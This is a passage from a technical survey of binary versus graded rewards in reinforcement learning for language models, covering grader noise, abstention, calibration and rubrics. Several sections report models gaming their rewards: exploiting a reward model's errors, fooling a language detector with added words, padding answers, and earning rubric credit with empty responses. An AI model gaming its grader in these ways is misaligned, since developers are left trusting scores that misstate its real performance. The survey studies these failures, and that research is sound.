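Going from a pass rate of 50 percent to one of 1 percent roughly triples this minimum. The actual delay can be much longer.

The proof assumes that each update follows the exact gradient, with no grading noise and no randomness from which responses the program samples. The limit would remain even with unlimited signals about every response. The limit concerns training time, unlike Frick and colleagues' rate, which is in n.

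A model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward that ranks all responses correctly, because the reward may give nearly the same score to every response the model is likely to produce. The model can learn faster from a reward that ranks most pairs wrongly but scores one good response far above everything else. The best reward also depends on the starting model. The proof uses two rewards, each singling out a different good response, and two groups of models, each of which almost never produces one of those responses. Similarly, a pass mark that separates a weak model's responses may not separate a strong model's.

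The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated the scores of a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models to imitate it and made one artificial reward that ranked responses perfectly but gave them very similar scores. The artificial reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imitations, which ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the model's own responses correctly. Training on the artificial reward still raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the imitations. Across the rewards compared, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28.

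This result concerns early progress. In longer runs, the true reward leveled off sooner under an imitation of it and sometimes fell. Unlike GRPO, the training algorithm also didn't divide by the group's standard deviation. That division would cancel a uniform shrinking of the scores, but it would also magnify any errors in them.

Viswanathan and colleagues object that variance in reward is useful only when the responses differ in quality. If equally good responses get different rewards, the model learns from the error in those rewards.

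#### A formula for pass-fail training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the speed of GRPO under random grading errors. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few types of response and assume large groups and small steps. In the simplest case, with one good type and one bad type, the share g of good responses grows at the speed

η × J × g²(1 − g)² / √(p(1 − p))

where η is the learning rate, p is the share of responses that pass, and J is, as before, 1 minus the rates of false negatives and false positives. With a perfect grader, p equals g and J equals 1, so the speed is proportional to [g(1 − g)]^1.5. It is highest at g = 50 percent and about 130 times lower at 1 percent.

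The calculations with several good types qualify the earlier argument that pass-fail rewards preserve the mix of equally good responses. The argument holds for the KL-penalized policy, but Rad and colleagues find that without the penalty, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, even though every correct approach earns the same reward. A common approach appears in more of the samples, so it receives more of the positive updates.

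### Adding detail inside pass and fail

A developer can also get a training signal from uniform groups by adding a graded score that separates responses with the same pass-fail result. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call their version HERO in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

HERO combines a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with a program that checks final answers to mathematics problems. The two make different mistakes. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68 percent of the correct ones. With a lenient pass mark, the reward model accepted 92 percent of the correct answers but also 46 percent of the wrong ones. A much stricter mark lowered these figures to 62 and 18 percent, and the reward model was less precise than the checker at every mark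 Tao and colleagues tried.

HERO first divides a group into passes and failures according to the checker. Within each class, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If x is the rescaled score, the reward is

failure: −α + 2αx

pass: 1 − β + 2βx

With α = β = 0.05, failures earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes earn between 0.95 and 1.05. Every pass outranks every failure, however much the reward model prefers the failure, as long as α + β is less than 1. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. (This weight has to act after GRPO's division, which would otherwise cancel it.)

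Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. In each cell of the table, the first number is the model's average accuracy in percent on four tests with easily checked answers. The second is its average on two tests with hard-to-check answers, where GPT-4o compared the model's answers with reference answers.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
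|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every row, and also did with a second, weaker model. Keeping the two classes apart seems to matter. When the researchers took a weighted average of the checker's result and the reward model's score, accuracy on the easily checked tests was between 55.9 and 58.7 percent, compared with 62.0 for HERO. Replacing the reward model with one ten times as large hardly changed the results.

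The researchers attribute much of the gain to uniform groups, but their comparisons don't isolate this cause. They didn't include a checker-only run that used DAPO's method of replacing uniform groups with mixed ones. They also don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences, such as 55.1 against 56.8, are weak evidence.

#### Does the reward model's error come back?

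When a group contains both passes and failures, the reward model has little influence. If four of eight responses pass and the scores within each class are evenly spaced, the pushes range from +0.90 to +1.10 for passes and from −1.10 to −0.90 for failures. A response that exploits the reward model can therefore gain at most 0.2.

The small range offers no such protection when all eight responses fail. Their rewards then lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO divides by a standard deviation of only 0.03. The response the reward model scores highest gets a push of about +1.5, more than a correct answer gets in the mixed group. The same happens when all eight pass. In these groups, the reward model's scores alone determine the pushes, so any persistent error in the scores has its full effect on training.

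When the pass rate is 1 or 95 percent, most groups of eight responses either all pass or all fail, so the risk is highest at the beginning and end of successful training. The checker still provides some protection. When other responses to the same prompt pass, it discourages habits that raise the reward model's score but make answers wrong. It cannot correct these habits on problems the model never solves.

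Training on the reward model alone shows how serious its errors can be. On problems that are hard to check, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to under 20 percent at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. HERO's final results show no such collapse, so the checker seems to have limited the effect of the reward model's errors in these runs.

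Graded scores are probably safer among failures than among passes. One wrong solution can be much closer to correct than another, but two correct answers to a mathematics problem are often equally good, and any difference in their scores is then the kind Viswanathan and colleagues warn about. In one of Tao and colleagues' experiments, adding graded scores only among the failures raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 percent on the easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 percent on hard-to-check answers.

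### Why some random noise costs so little

The small losses that Plesner and colleagues found under random noise owe much to how they added it.

One study trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, sampling a group of 16 programs per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. The main experiment corrupted whole groups, turning every pass into a failure and every failure into a pass. This reverses all of a group's pushes, as long as every response contains code. If 10 percent of groups are corrupted, the average push is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its normal size and still points in the right direction.

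The best average reward on 90 held-out problems, scored without noise, was 0.900 after noise-free training, 0.892 with 15 percent noise, 0.880 with 30 percent and 0.817 with 40 percent. At 50 percent, correct and reversed updates cancel out, but the score still rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. The noise did not affect the penalty for missing code, so the model could still learn from that.

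Corrupting individual responses reduced performance more than corrupting whole groups. At a noise rate of 10 percent, the best score was 0.864 with individual responses corrupted and 0.891 with whole groups corrupted. GLM4 9B showed a similar difference, although most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

Uniform groups offer a possible explanation. Suppose all 16 programs fail every test. If noise corrupts the whole group, they all get full marks, and the group still has no effect because it is uniform. If the noise instead strikes each program separately with a probability of 10 percent, at least one program gets an undeserved pass in 81 percent of such groups. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it a push of about +3.9, so a group that should have had no effect has one of the strongest.

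In a short check on graduate-level science questions, with a related algorithm and one run per setting, the best score was 60.0 percent without noise and 60.3 percent with 30 percent noise. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's ratings kept rising.

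The small losses in the main experiment therefore apply to fresh error, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the errors of a weak test suite are persistent.

### Are false negatives worse than false positives?

In Frick and colleagues' baseline model, false negatives are costlier than false positives because workers must be paid for bearing risk. That reason has no counterpart in AI training, where experiments with graders mostly find that false positives do more harm.

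Plesner and colleagues tried to compare the two errors directly, but their design couldn't separate them. They randomly decided whether to fail a whole group and, separately, whether to pass it. If only one of these happened, every answer in the group got the same result and the model learned nothing from it, whichever error it was. If both happened, training pushed the model in the opposite direction. Swapping the two error rates therefore changes nothing, apart from the effect of the penalty for missing code.

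Rad and colleagues flipped the results of individual Python programs instead. Their model improved when J was positive and lost accuracy when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 after clean training.

The formula for GRPO's speed suggests why. Suppose 15 percent of a model's responses are good, and compare a grader with 60 percent false positives and 10 percent false negatives with one that has these rates reversed. J is 0.3 for both. The first grader passes 64.5 percent of all responses and the second passes 14.5 percent, so GRPO divides by 0.48 and 0.35 respectively. Learning is about 36 percent faster with the second grader, because the first grader's many false positives obscure the model's few good responses. If 85 percent of the responses are good,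 learning is faster with the first grader by the same margin, because the second grader's many false negatives obscure the few bad responses.

Rad and colleagues' results for late training show the second effect. If good responses never fail, the share of bad responses eventually shrinks like 1/t² with training time t, but with any fixed rate of false negatives it shrinks only like 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes ten times as much training instead of about three times. The false negatives keep the spread of rewards from falling towards zero as the model improves, so GRPO stops magnifying the few bad responses that remain. False positives alone don't have this effect.

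This is the closest training comes to the contract theorem's concern with false negatives, but the resemblance is limited. The rates 1/t² and 1/t depend on training time, not on n. More tests per response can make both errors rarer and so bring J close to 1. Even then, a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time learns about 130 times more slowly than one that succeeds half the time.

#### Errors in real graders

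Rule-based graders often reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent of which were correct. In a method called TinyV, a small language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. The method raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent longer. Its developers didn't report how many wrong answers it let through.

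Models can often learn to avoid a grader's false negatives. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost every response failed at first, so there was little to learn from. Eventually one model switched to Chinese, while the other added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language, and both then improved at arithmetic. Models can't learn to avoid false negatives if the grader rejects every answer in a subject, because all the responses in each group get the same reward.

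Persistent false positives are more dangerous, but they don't always do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which tests that accepted some incorrect programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. The model never learned to seek out those programs.

A developer usually can't tell from the rewards which of these cases she faces. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what she observes during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted responses, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some responses to see whether they are actually correct, and using the results to correct the update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the grader's push towards accepted errors, it makes those errors less likely and correct responses more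 likely at the current policy. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some responses achieved both.

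## Partial credit, guessing and abstaining

A model can learn quickly from a reward and still learn the wrong behavior. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, the model does best by answering every question, even when it knows very little. An answer with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) prove that guessing is better than abstaining under any pass-or-fail grader that gives no credit for abstaining. Suppose there are N possible answers and the model knows only that the grader will accept at least one of them. The answers' chances of acceptance then add up to at least 1, so some answer has a chance of at least 1/N, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

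The developer can change this by making a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. The model then does best to answer only if its chance of being right is above

threshold = (abstaining − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

where each word stands for the reward that the response earns.

| Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | always |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | above 50% confidence |
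| 1 | 0 | −3 | above 75% confidence |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | above 75% confidence |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

With only two levels, "I don't know" has to earn the same as either a wrong answer or a correct one, so the threshold is either 0 or 100 percent. Any threshold in between needs a third level, even if the grader never makes a mistake, so more signals about each answer wouldn't help.

### Giving abstention its own level

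In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the rewards in the first two rows of the table. Their binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Using −1 instead of 0 as the lower level doesn't change the threshold. Their three-level reward gives 0 for "I don't know". They trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections.

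With the three-level reward, the average reward in a GRPO group is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Training thus applies the 50 percent threshold without the model stating its confidence. In a group with two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90, respectively. With the binary reward, correct answers in the same group get +1.73, while abstentions and wrong answers both get −0.58.

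The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, averaged over the four collections. The remaining responses are abstentions. In half of the tests, the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Model | Before training: correct / wrong | Two levels: correct / wrong | Three levels: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
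| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, without | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers in every row and almost eliminated abstention, but the three-level reward produced far fewer wrong answers. Wei and colleagues rank the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This measure equals the average three-level reward, so it favors the model trained on that reward.

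The result doesn't depend much on this choice, though. For Llama with documents, the three-level reward lowers the rate of correct answers by 7.8 points and the rate of wrong answers by 28.9 points. It is better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than 0.27 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In the other three rows, the break-even figure is between 0.13 and 0.29.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents on CRAG. At a reward of −0.5 (a confidence threshold of 25 percent), the model abstained on 15.4 percent of questions and got 26.9 percent wrong. At 0, it abstained on 24.0 percent and got 19.4 percent wrong. At +0.5 (a threshold of 75 percent), it abstained on 33.7 percent and got 15.8 percent wrong. They conclude that 0 is best, which is true if an abstention is worth nothing to the user. If an abstention is worth half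 as much as a correct answer, the model trained at +0.5 scores higher, at about 52 against 49. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the abstention reward controls this trade-off, and that moderate values can greatly reduce wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

A more elaborate binary reward closed only part of the difference. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, counted "I don't know" as the right response. For Llama with documents, this lowered the average share of wrong answers from 47.7 to 38.3 percent, still twice the 18.8 percent under the three-level reward. One reason may be that a model that gets a question right only 2 percent of the time would almost always answer it correctly at least once in 256 attempts.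 The question would then count as known, and guessing would still be the best response.

#### When the grader rejects correct answers

The three-level reward is sensitive to false negatives. If the grader rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answer that is right with probability p passes with probability p(1 − f). Once f exceeds one-half, even a model that is certain of its answer does better by abstaining.

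This may explain what happened when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based program. The share of wrong answers fell to 3.6 percent, but the trained model abstained on about 96 percent of questions and gave almost no correct answers. They attribute this to the program's cruder judgments.

Abstaining here resembles a worker turning down a contract. The model earns the same reward for abstaining however accurate the grader is, so a grader that often fails good work makes the model stop answering. In most of the earlier training experiments, passing bad work did more harm than failing good work, but those models had no response with a guaranteed reward. Unlike an employer, who must pay for a higher wage, a developer can raise the reward for accepted answers at no cost.

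### Rewarding accurate confidence

A three-level reward fixes the threshold before training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to state how confident it is, which lets each user choose a threshold later. Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The reward is

C − (q − C)²

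The squared term is the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

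Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get the highest possible reward, 0, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being right would average −0.21 at best. Damani and colleagues point out that replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, can also reward wrong answers over sincere ones, even when the reward for correctness is kept. A deliberately wrong answer then gets 0, while a sincere one averages less than 0 unless its chance of being right is above about 65 percent.

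The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. A third of the questions were missing one of the two relevant paragraphs, and another third were missing both. Accuracy was 62.1 percent with the calibration reward and 63.0 percent with a plain correctness reward. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the difference between each group's confidence and accuracy. The average difference was 0.03 with the calibration reward and 0.37 with the correctness reward.

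On six other collections of questions, the model's calibration error was 0.40 before training. Training with the pass-or-fail correctness reward raised it to 0.46, making the model's stated confidence slightly less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Training with the calibration reward roughly halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large.

The comparison is a little uneven, because the model with the correctness reward was never trained to state its confidence. But asking it to reason about its uncertainty first lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the difference seems to come from the reward. A developer could also keep the binary reward and train a second model to predict which answers are right. That lowered the error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other collections, but it requires training and running two models.

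The calibration reward is graded, but the grader still provides only one pass-or-fail result on the answer. The other levels come from the confidence that the model states. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tests a graded estimate of uncertainty as the target instead of a single right-or-wrong label. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' combination of correctness and the Brier score.

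None of this stops a model from guessing. An answer with a 5 percent chance of being right still earns 0.0025 on average if the model states that chance, so answering is always worthwhile. Users have to discard the answers with low stated confidence themselves.

### All or nothing for long answers

A long response, such as a biography, can contain thirty claims, some true and some false, and a graded reward could give credit for the true ones. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue for an all-or-nothing reward instead. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts a set of retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

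They collected prompts from real conversations with chatbots, kept those that called for checkable facts, and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, a search program selected eight passages from these pages, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the response for contradictions with those passages. The main graded alternative was VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and calculates the share of them that the evidence supports.

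The table gives results for two Qwen3 models. The hallucination rate is the percentage of false or unsupported claims in long answers and the percentage of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the model's open-ended answers to another model's. The last column gives the average score on ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

| Model and reward | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten tests |
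|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rates and, unlike VeriScore, didn't make open-ended answers noticeably worse. For the larger model, its lead over VeriScore on long answers was small, with almost identical rates on one of the two tests (29.2 and 29.5 percent). The two methods differed more on short answers, where abstaining matters most, and on AlpacaEval.

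#### Padding and omission

VeriScore rewards padding. If the evidence supports eight of ten claims, the score is 0.8, and adding ten obvious truths raises it to 0.9 without correcting the two unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on VeriScore wrote more general and less informative text. Binary RAR gives no extra reward for adding true claims.

However, leaving out any doubtful claim raises the chance of a reward. If each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of passing, a response with thirty claims passes 21 percent of the time and one with fourteen passes 49 percent of the time. An empty response is safest. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the model did learn to write very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The summary of the ICML 2026 version describes the reward as immune to vaguer or shorter answers, which is right only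 if the penalty is strong enough.

With the stronger penalty, Qwen3-8B seems to have left out mostly incorrect claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

#### What the penalty preserves

The ICML version includes a proof that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from the earlier formula for a KL-penalized policy, under which responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Suppose that, before training, 30 percent of responses to a prompt are detailed and error-free, 9 percent are brief and error-free, 1 percent are abstentions and 60 percent contain an error. If training eliminates nearly all responses with errors, the first three shares become about 75, 22.5 and 2.5 percent, which keeps their ratio at 30 to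 9 to 1.

The result is about relative probabilities on one prompt after training has fully converged. It treats anything the verifier passes as error-free, including false claims that the documents don't address. It also depends on the penalty, because GRPO without one gradually narrows the mix, as described earlier.

Abstentions pass the test too, so on short questions Binary RAR matches the last row of the first table, where answering never pays. The penalty is what keeps the model answering. On a new question, the model can't know whether its answer will pass, but it can choose between answering and abstaining according to its confidence p. If training makes that choice optimally, it multiplies the odds of abstaining by

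exp[(1 − p)/β]

Suppose the odds of abstaining were 1 to 1,000 before training and β is 0.1. After training, the model abstains 0.3 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident and 89 percent of the time when it is 10 percent confident. It abstains more often than it answers when its confidence is below 31 percent. With a penalty ten times weaker, that threshold rises to 93 percent. The penalty therefore creates a threshold that the two-level reward lacks, but the developer controls it only indirectly, because it also depends on how often the model abstained before training.

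The experiments used much smaller values of β than this, for which the formula predicts almost constant abstention. The trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 percent of questions in PopQA, many of which concern obscure people and things, and on 27.5 percent of graduate-level science questions in GPQA. The rates were probably lower than predicted because training stopped long before it reached the limit that the formula describes.

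These were mostly questions the model would have answered incorrectly. Its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent on PopQA and from 50.0 to 28.3 percent on GPQA. Its share of correct answers also fell, by about 2 percentage points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA. When the model had to answer every question, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

#### Is the pass mark strict or lenient?

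Binary RAR fails a whole response if the documents contradict even one claim out of thirty. But the verifier is instructed to let a claim pass if the documents neither support nor contradict it.

Because of this leniency, a response isn't penalized for true statements that the eight passages don't mention, as it would be under VeriScore. But the leniency also lets through invented details about obscure subjects, since there may be no web page that contradicts them. These false positives are persistent, and a model could learn to exploit them. Even after training, biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims, 5 of which weren't correct according to the evaluation.

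Neither feature matches the lenient pass mark in Frick and colleagues' theorem. The theorem applies to many signals about the same action, whereas binary RAR checks for a single failure among claims about different facts.

#### Is the difference really about two levels?

In the main comparison, VeriScore and Binary RAR differ in more than the number of reward levels. VeriScore relies on a program to extract claims, judges them one by one, and penalizes those without support. Binary RAR judges the response as a whole and penalizes only contradictions. Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, because the models were getting worse at other tasks, and typically ran the others for 2,000. Stopping early probably helped VeriScore's results on general ability and may have limited its reduction in hallucinations.

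Three further experiments partly separate the effects of these differences. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a pass mark of 0.5, open-ended answers still got worse, so making the reward binary isn't enough to prevent the decline. When they kept the graded score but penalized only contradicted claims, the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. When they asked the Binary RAR verifier for a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles.

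The last variant comes closest to changing only the number of levels, because it keeps the verifier and judges the response as a whole. But its scale measures how confident the verifier is that the response contains an error, with 5 meaning uncertain. A response with one clear error among thirty claims would get about as low a rating as one with ten errors. The experiment therefore supports using a binary verdict rather than a graded confidence rating, but it is weaker evidence about giving credit for each correct part.

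### Partial credit from rubrics

Many tasks have no single test that separates good answers from bad ones, so researchers often use rubrics, the lists of weighted criteria described earlier. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor's question about a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A formula gives a total requirement of 780 units of bicarbonate, but a safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the right formula and recommending the safe dose. Others concern the explanation, the patient's data and the risk of overcorrection.

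Gunjal and colleagues give each essential criterion a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall that the response avoids 0.9. Under these weights, a response that calculates correctly but recommends all 780 units at once could earn roughly 40 to 50 percent of the full reward, depending on how the judge reads one criterion. It would earn nothing under a rule that required every criterion to be met.

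The two rules also reward different improvements. Suppose a model meets one criterion 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, independently. If it is rewarded only for meeting both, its average reward is 0.09. Raising its success on the weaker criterion by 10 points adds 0.09, while raising its success on the stronger one by the same amount adds only 0.01. With equal partial credit, either improvement adds 0.05. The all-or-nothing rule favors work on the weakest part of a response, while partial credit favors work on whichever criterion earns the most credit for the least change. But if the model almost never meets the weaker criterion, the all-or-nothing reward gives it little to learn from.

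#### How to combine the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The researchers compared two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

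The implicit version did better overall. Compared with a judge rating responses without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each one. Gunjal and colleagues describe the explicit sum as easier to interpret but brittle, because someone has to choose the weights.

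In a smaller experiment, they trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating based on a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rating based on a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating based on a rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating based on a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

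A reference answer alone improved the score about as much as a rubric alone, so part of the gain from the best rubrics comes from the reference answers behind them. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which may favor models trained on rubrics. The gain on multiple-choice science questions is useful evidence because those questions aren't graded with rubrics.

Rubrics with only essential criteria led to a score of 34.9 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for complete rubrics. Removing the labels that mark a criterion as essential or optional raised the score to 38.8 percent. This experiment therefore supports using more criteria but gives no reason to weight them carefully. The researchers don't give a range for these scores, and differences of two or three points may partly be chance.

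These experiments only compare ways to produce a graded score. They show that partial credit can work where there is no simple correctness test, but they can't show that it works better than pass or fail, because none of them tests a reward that requires a response to meet every criterion.

The same is true of the results in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026). The researchers derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the weighted criteria. The judge could consult source material that the model never saw during training. The trained model earned 71.7 percent of the available reward on new rubrics. It also outscored the original model on four mathematics and science tests, none of which came from the training documents. Bhattarai and colleagues present these results as an argument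 for partial credit, but they compare the trained model with the original, and training on a binary reward might also have improved scores.

A rubric can also give credit for doing nothing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common formula in which a response earns points both for meeting desirable criteria and for avoiding undesirable ones. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and three describe faults, an empty response avoids all three and earns 30 percent of the points.

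Developers can use more than one kind of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone. HERO, described earlier, combines a pass-or-fail check with graded scores on the same question.

### The experiments side by side

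The table lists what each experiment compared and what stayed the same.

| Experiment | Coarser reward | More finely graded reward | Held fixed | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main comparison | No contradiction: 1, otherwise 0 | Share of supported claims | Starting models and tests | Coarser, on hallucination and open-ended answers |
| Chen and colleagues, rating variant | No contradiction: 1, otherwise 0 | Verifier's rating from 0 to 10 | Starting model and verifier | Coarser |
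| Wei and colleagues | Correct or not | Correct, abstained or wrong | Starting models, training questions and algorithm | Graded for avoiding wrong answers, coarser for number of correct ones |
| Damani and colleagues | Correct or not | Correctness minus the Brier score | Starting model, training questions and algorithm | Graded for calibration, about equal for accuracy |
| Gunjal and colleagues | None | Ratings and weighted sums, with and without rubrics | Starting model, judge and algorithm | Rating based on a full rubric |
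| Bhattarai and colleagues | None | Weighted rubric | Not a comparison of rewards | Trained model, compared with the original |

None of these experiments varies n, the number of independent signals about the same response, the way the theorems do. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics with only essential criteria contain fewer checks, but each criterion concerns a different part of the answer, so removing some also changes what the model is rewarded for. Patel and colleagues did vary the number of signals by having a judge rate each response up to 32 times, but both methods they compared started from ratings with ten levels. To test the theorems' ranking, researchers would have to train the same model with, say, 5, 10, 20 and 50 independent checks of each response, once with a binary reward and once with a linear one, and measure how quickly the remaining errors declined in each case.

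## Strategies the designer did not foresee

Such an experiment would cover only the mistakes its checks can detect. A worker or a model may also find a way to score well that nobody thought of when writing the checks.

People call a reward scheme robust for three reasons: its convergence rate is the same whatever the agent's tastes, it still works when scores are noisy, or it still works when the agent has options the designer never listed. Binary contracts are robust to tastes, because Frick and colleagues' rate D doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Tolerance of noise depends mostly on whether the errors are new each time or persistent. The theorem doesn't cover unlisted options, because the principal builds her test from the known signal distributions of known deviations.

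### What a test misses

Suppose a worker passes 90 percent of his tests if he is careful, which lowers his utility by 10 units, and 50 percent if he is careless, which lowers it by 6. His employer runs twenty tests and pays the high wage if he passes at least twelve. He then discovers a shortcut that she doesn't know about, which passes 70 percent of the tests and lowers his utility by 8.5 units.

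The shortcut earns the worker the high wage 89 percent of the time, so his pay is worth about 9.4 units on average, which leaves him 0.9 units better off than careful work does. More tests would make the shortcut even more reliable. With 100 tests and a pass mark just above half, it would succeed practically every time. If the employer had known about the shortcut, she could have raised the pass mark, because its results have a KL divergence of 0.15 from those of careful work and enough tests would reveal the difference.

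The linear contract from the same example pays 1 + 10 × (share of tests passed) in utility. It happens to deter this shortcut, because it would pay him 8 units and the shortcut costs him 8.5. If the shortcut cost only 7.5, he would take it under linear pay too.

Some deviations are beyond the reach of any contract. Let a′ be an action that costs the agent less than the target a* and produces exactly the same distribution of signals. The KL divergence between them is then zero, and every contract pays the same on average for both actions. The incentive constraint therefore reduces to

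−c(a*) ≥ −c(a′)

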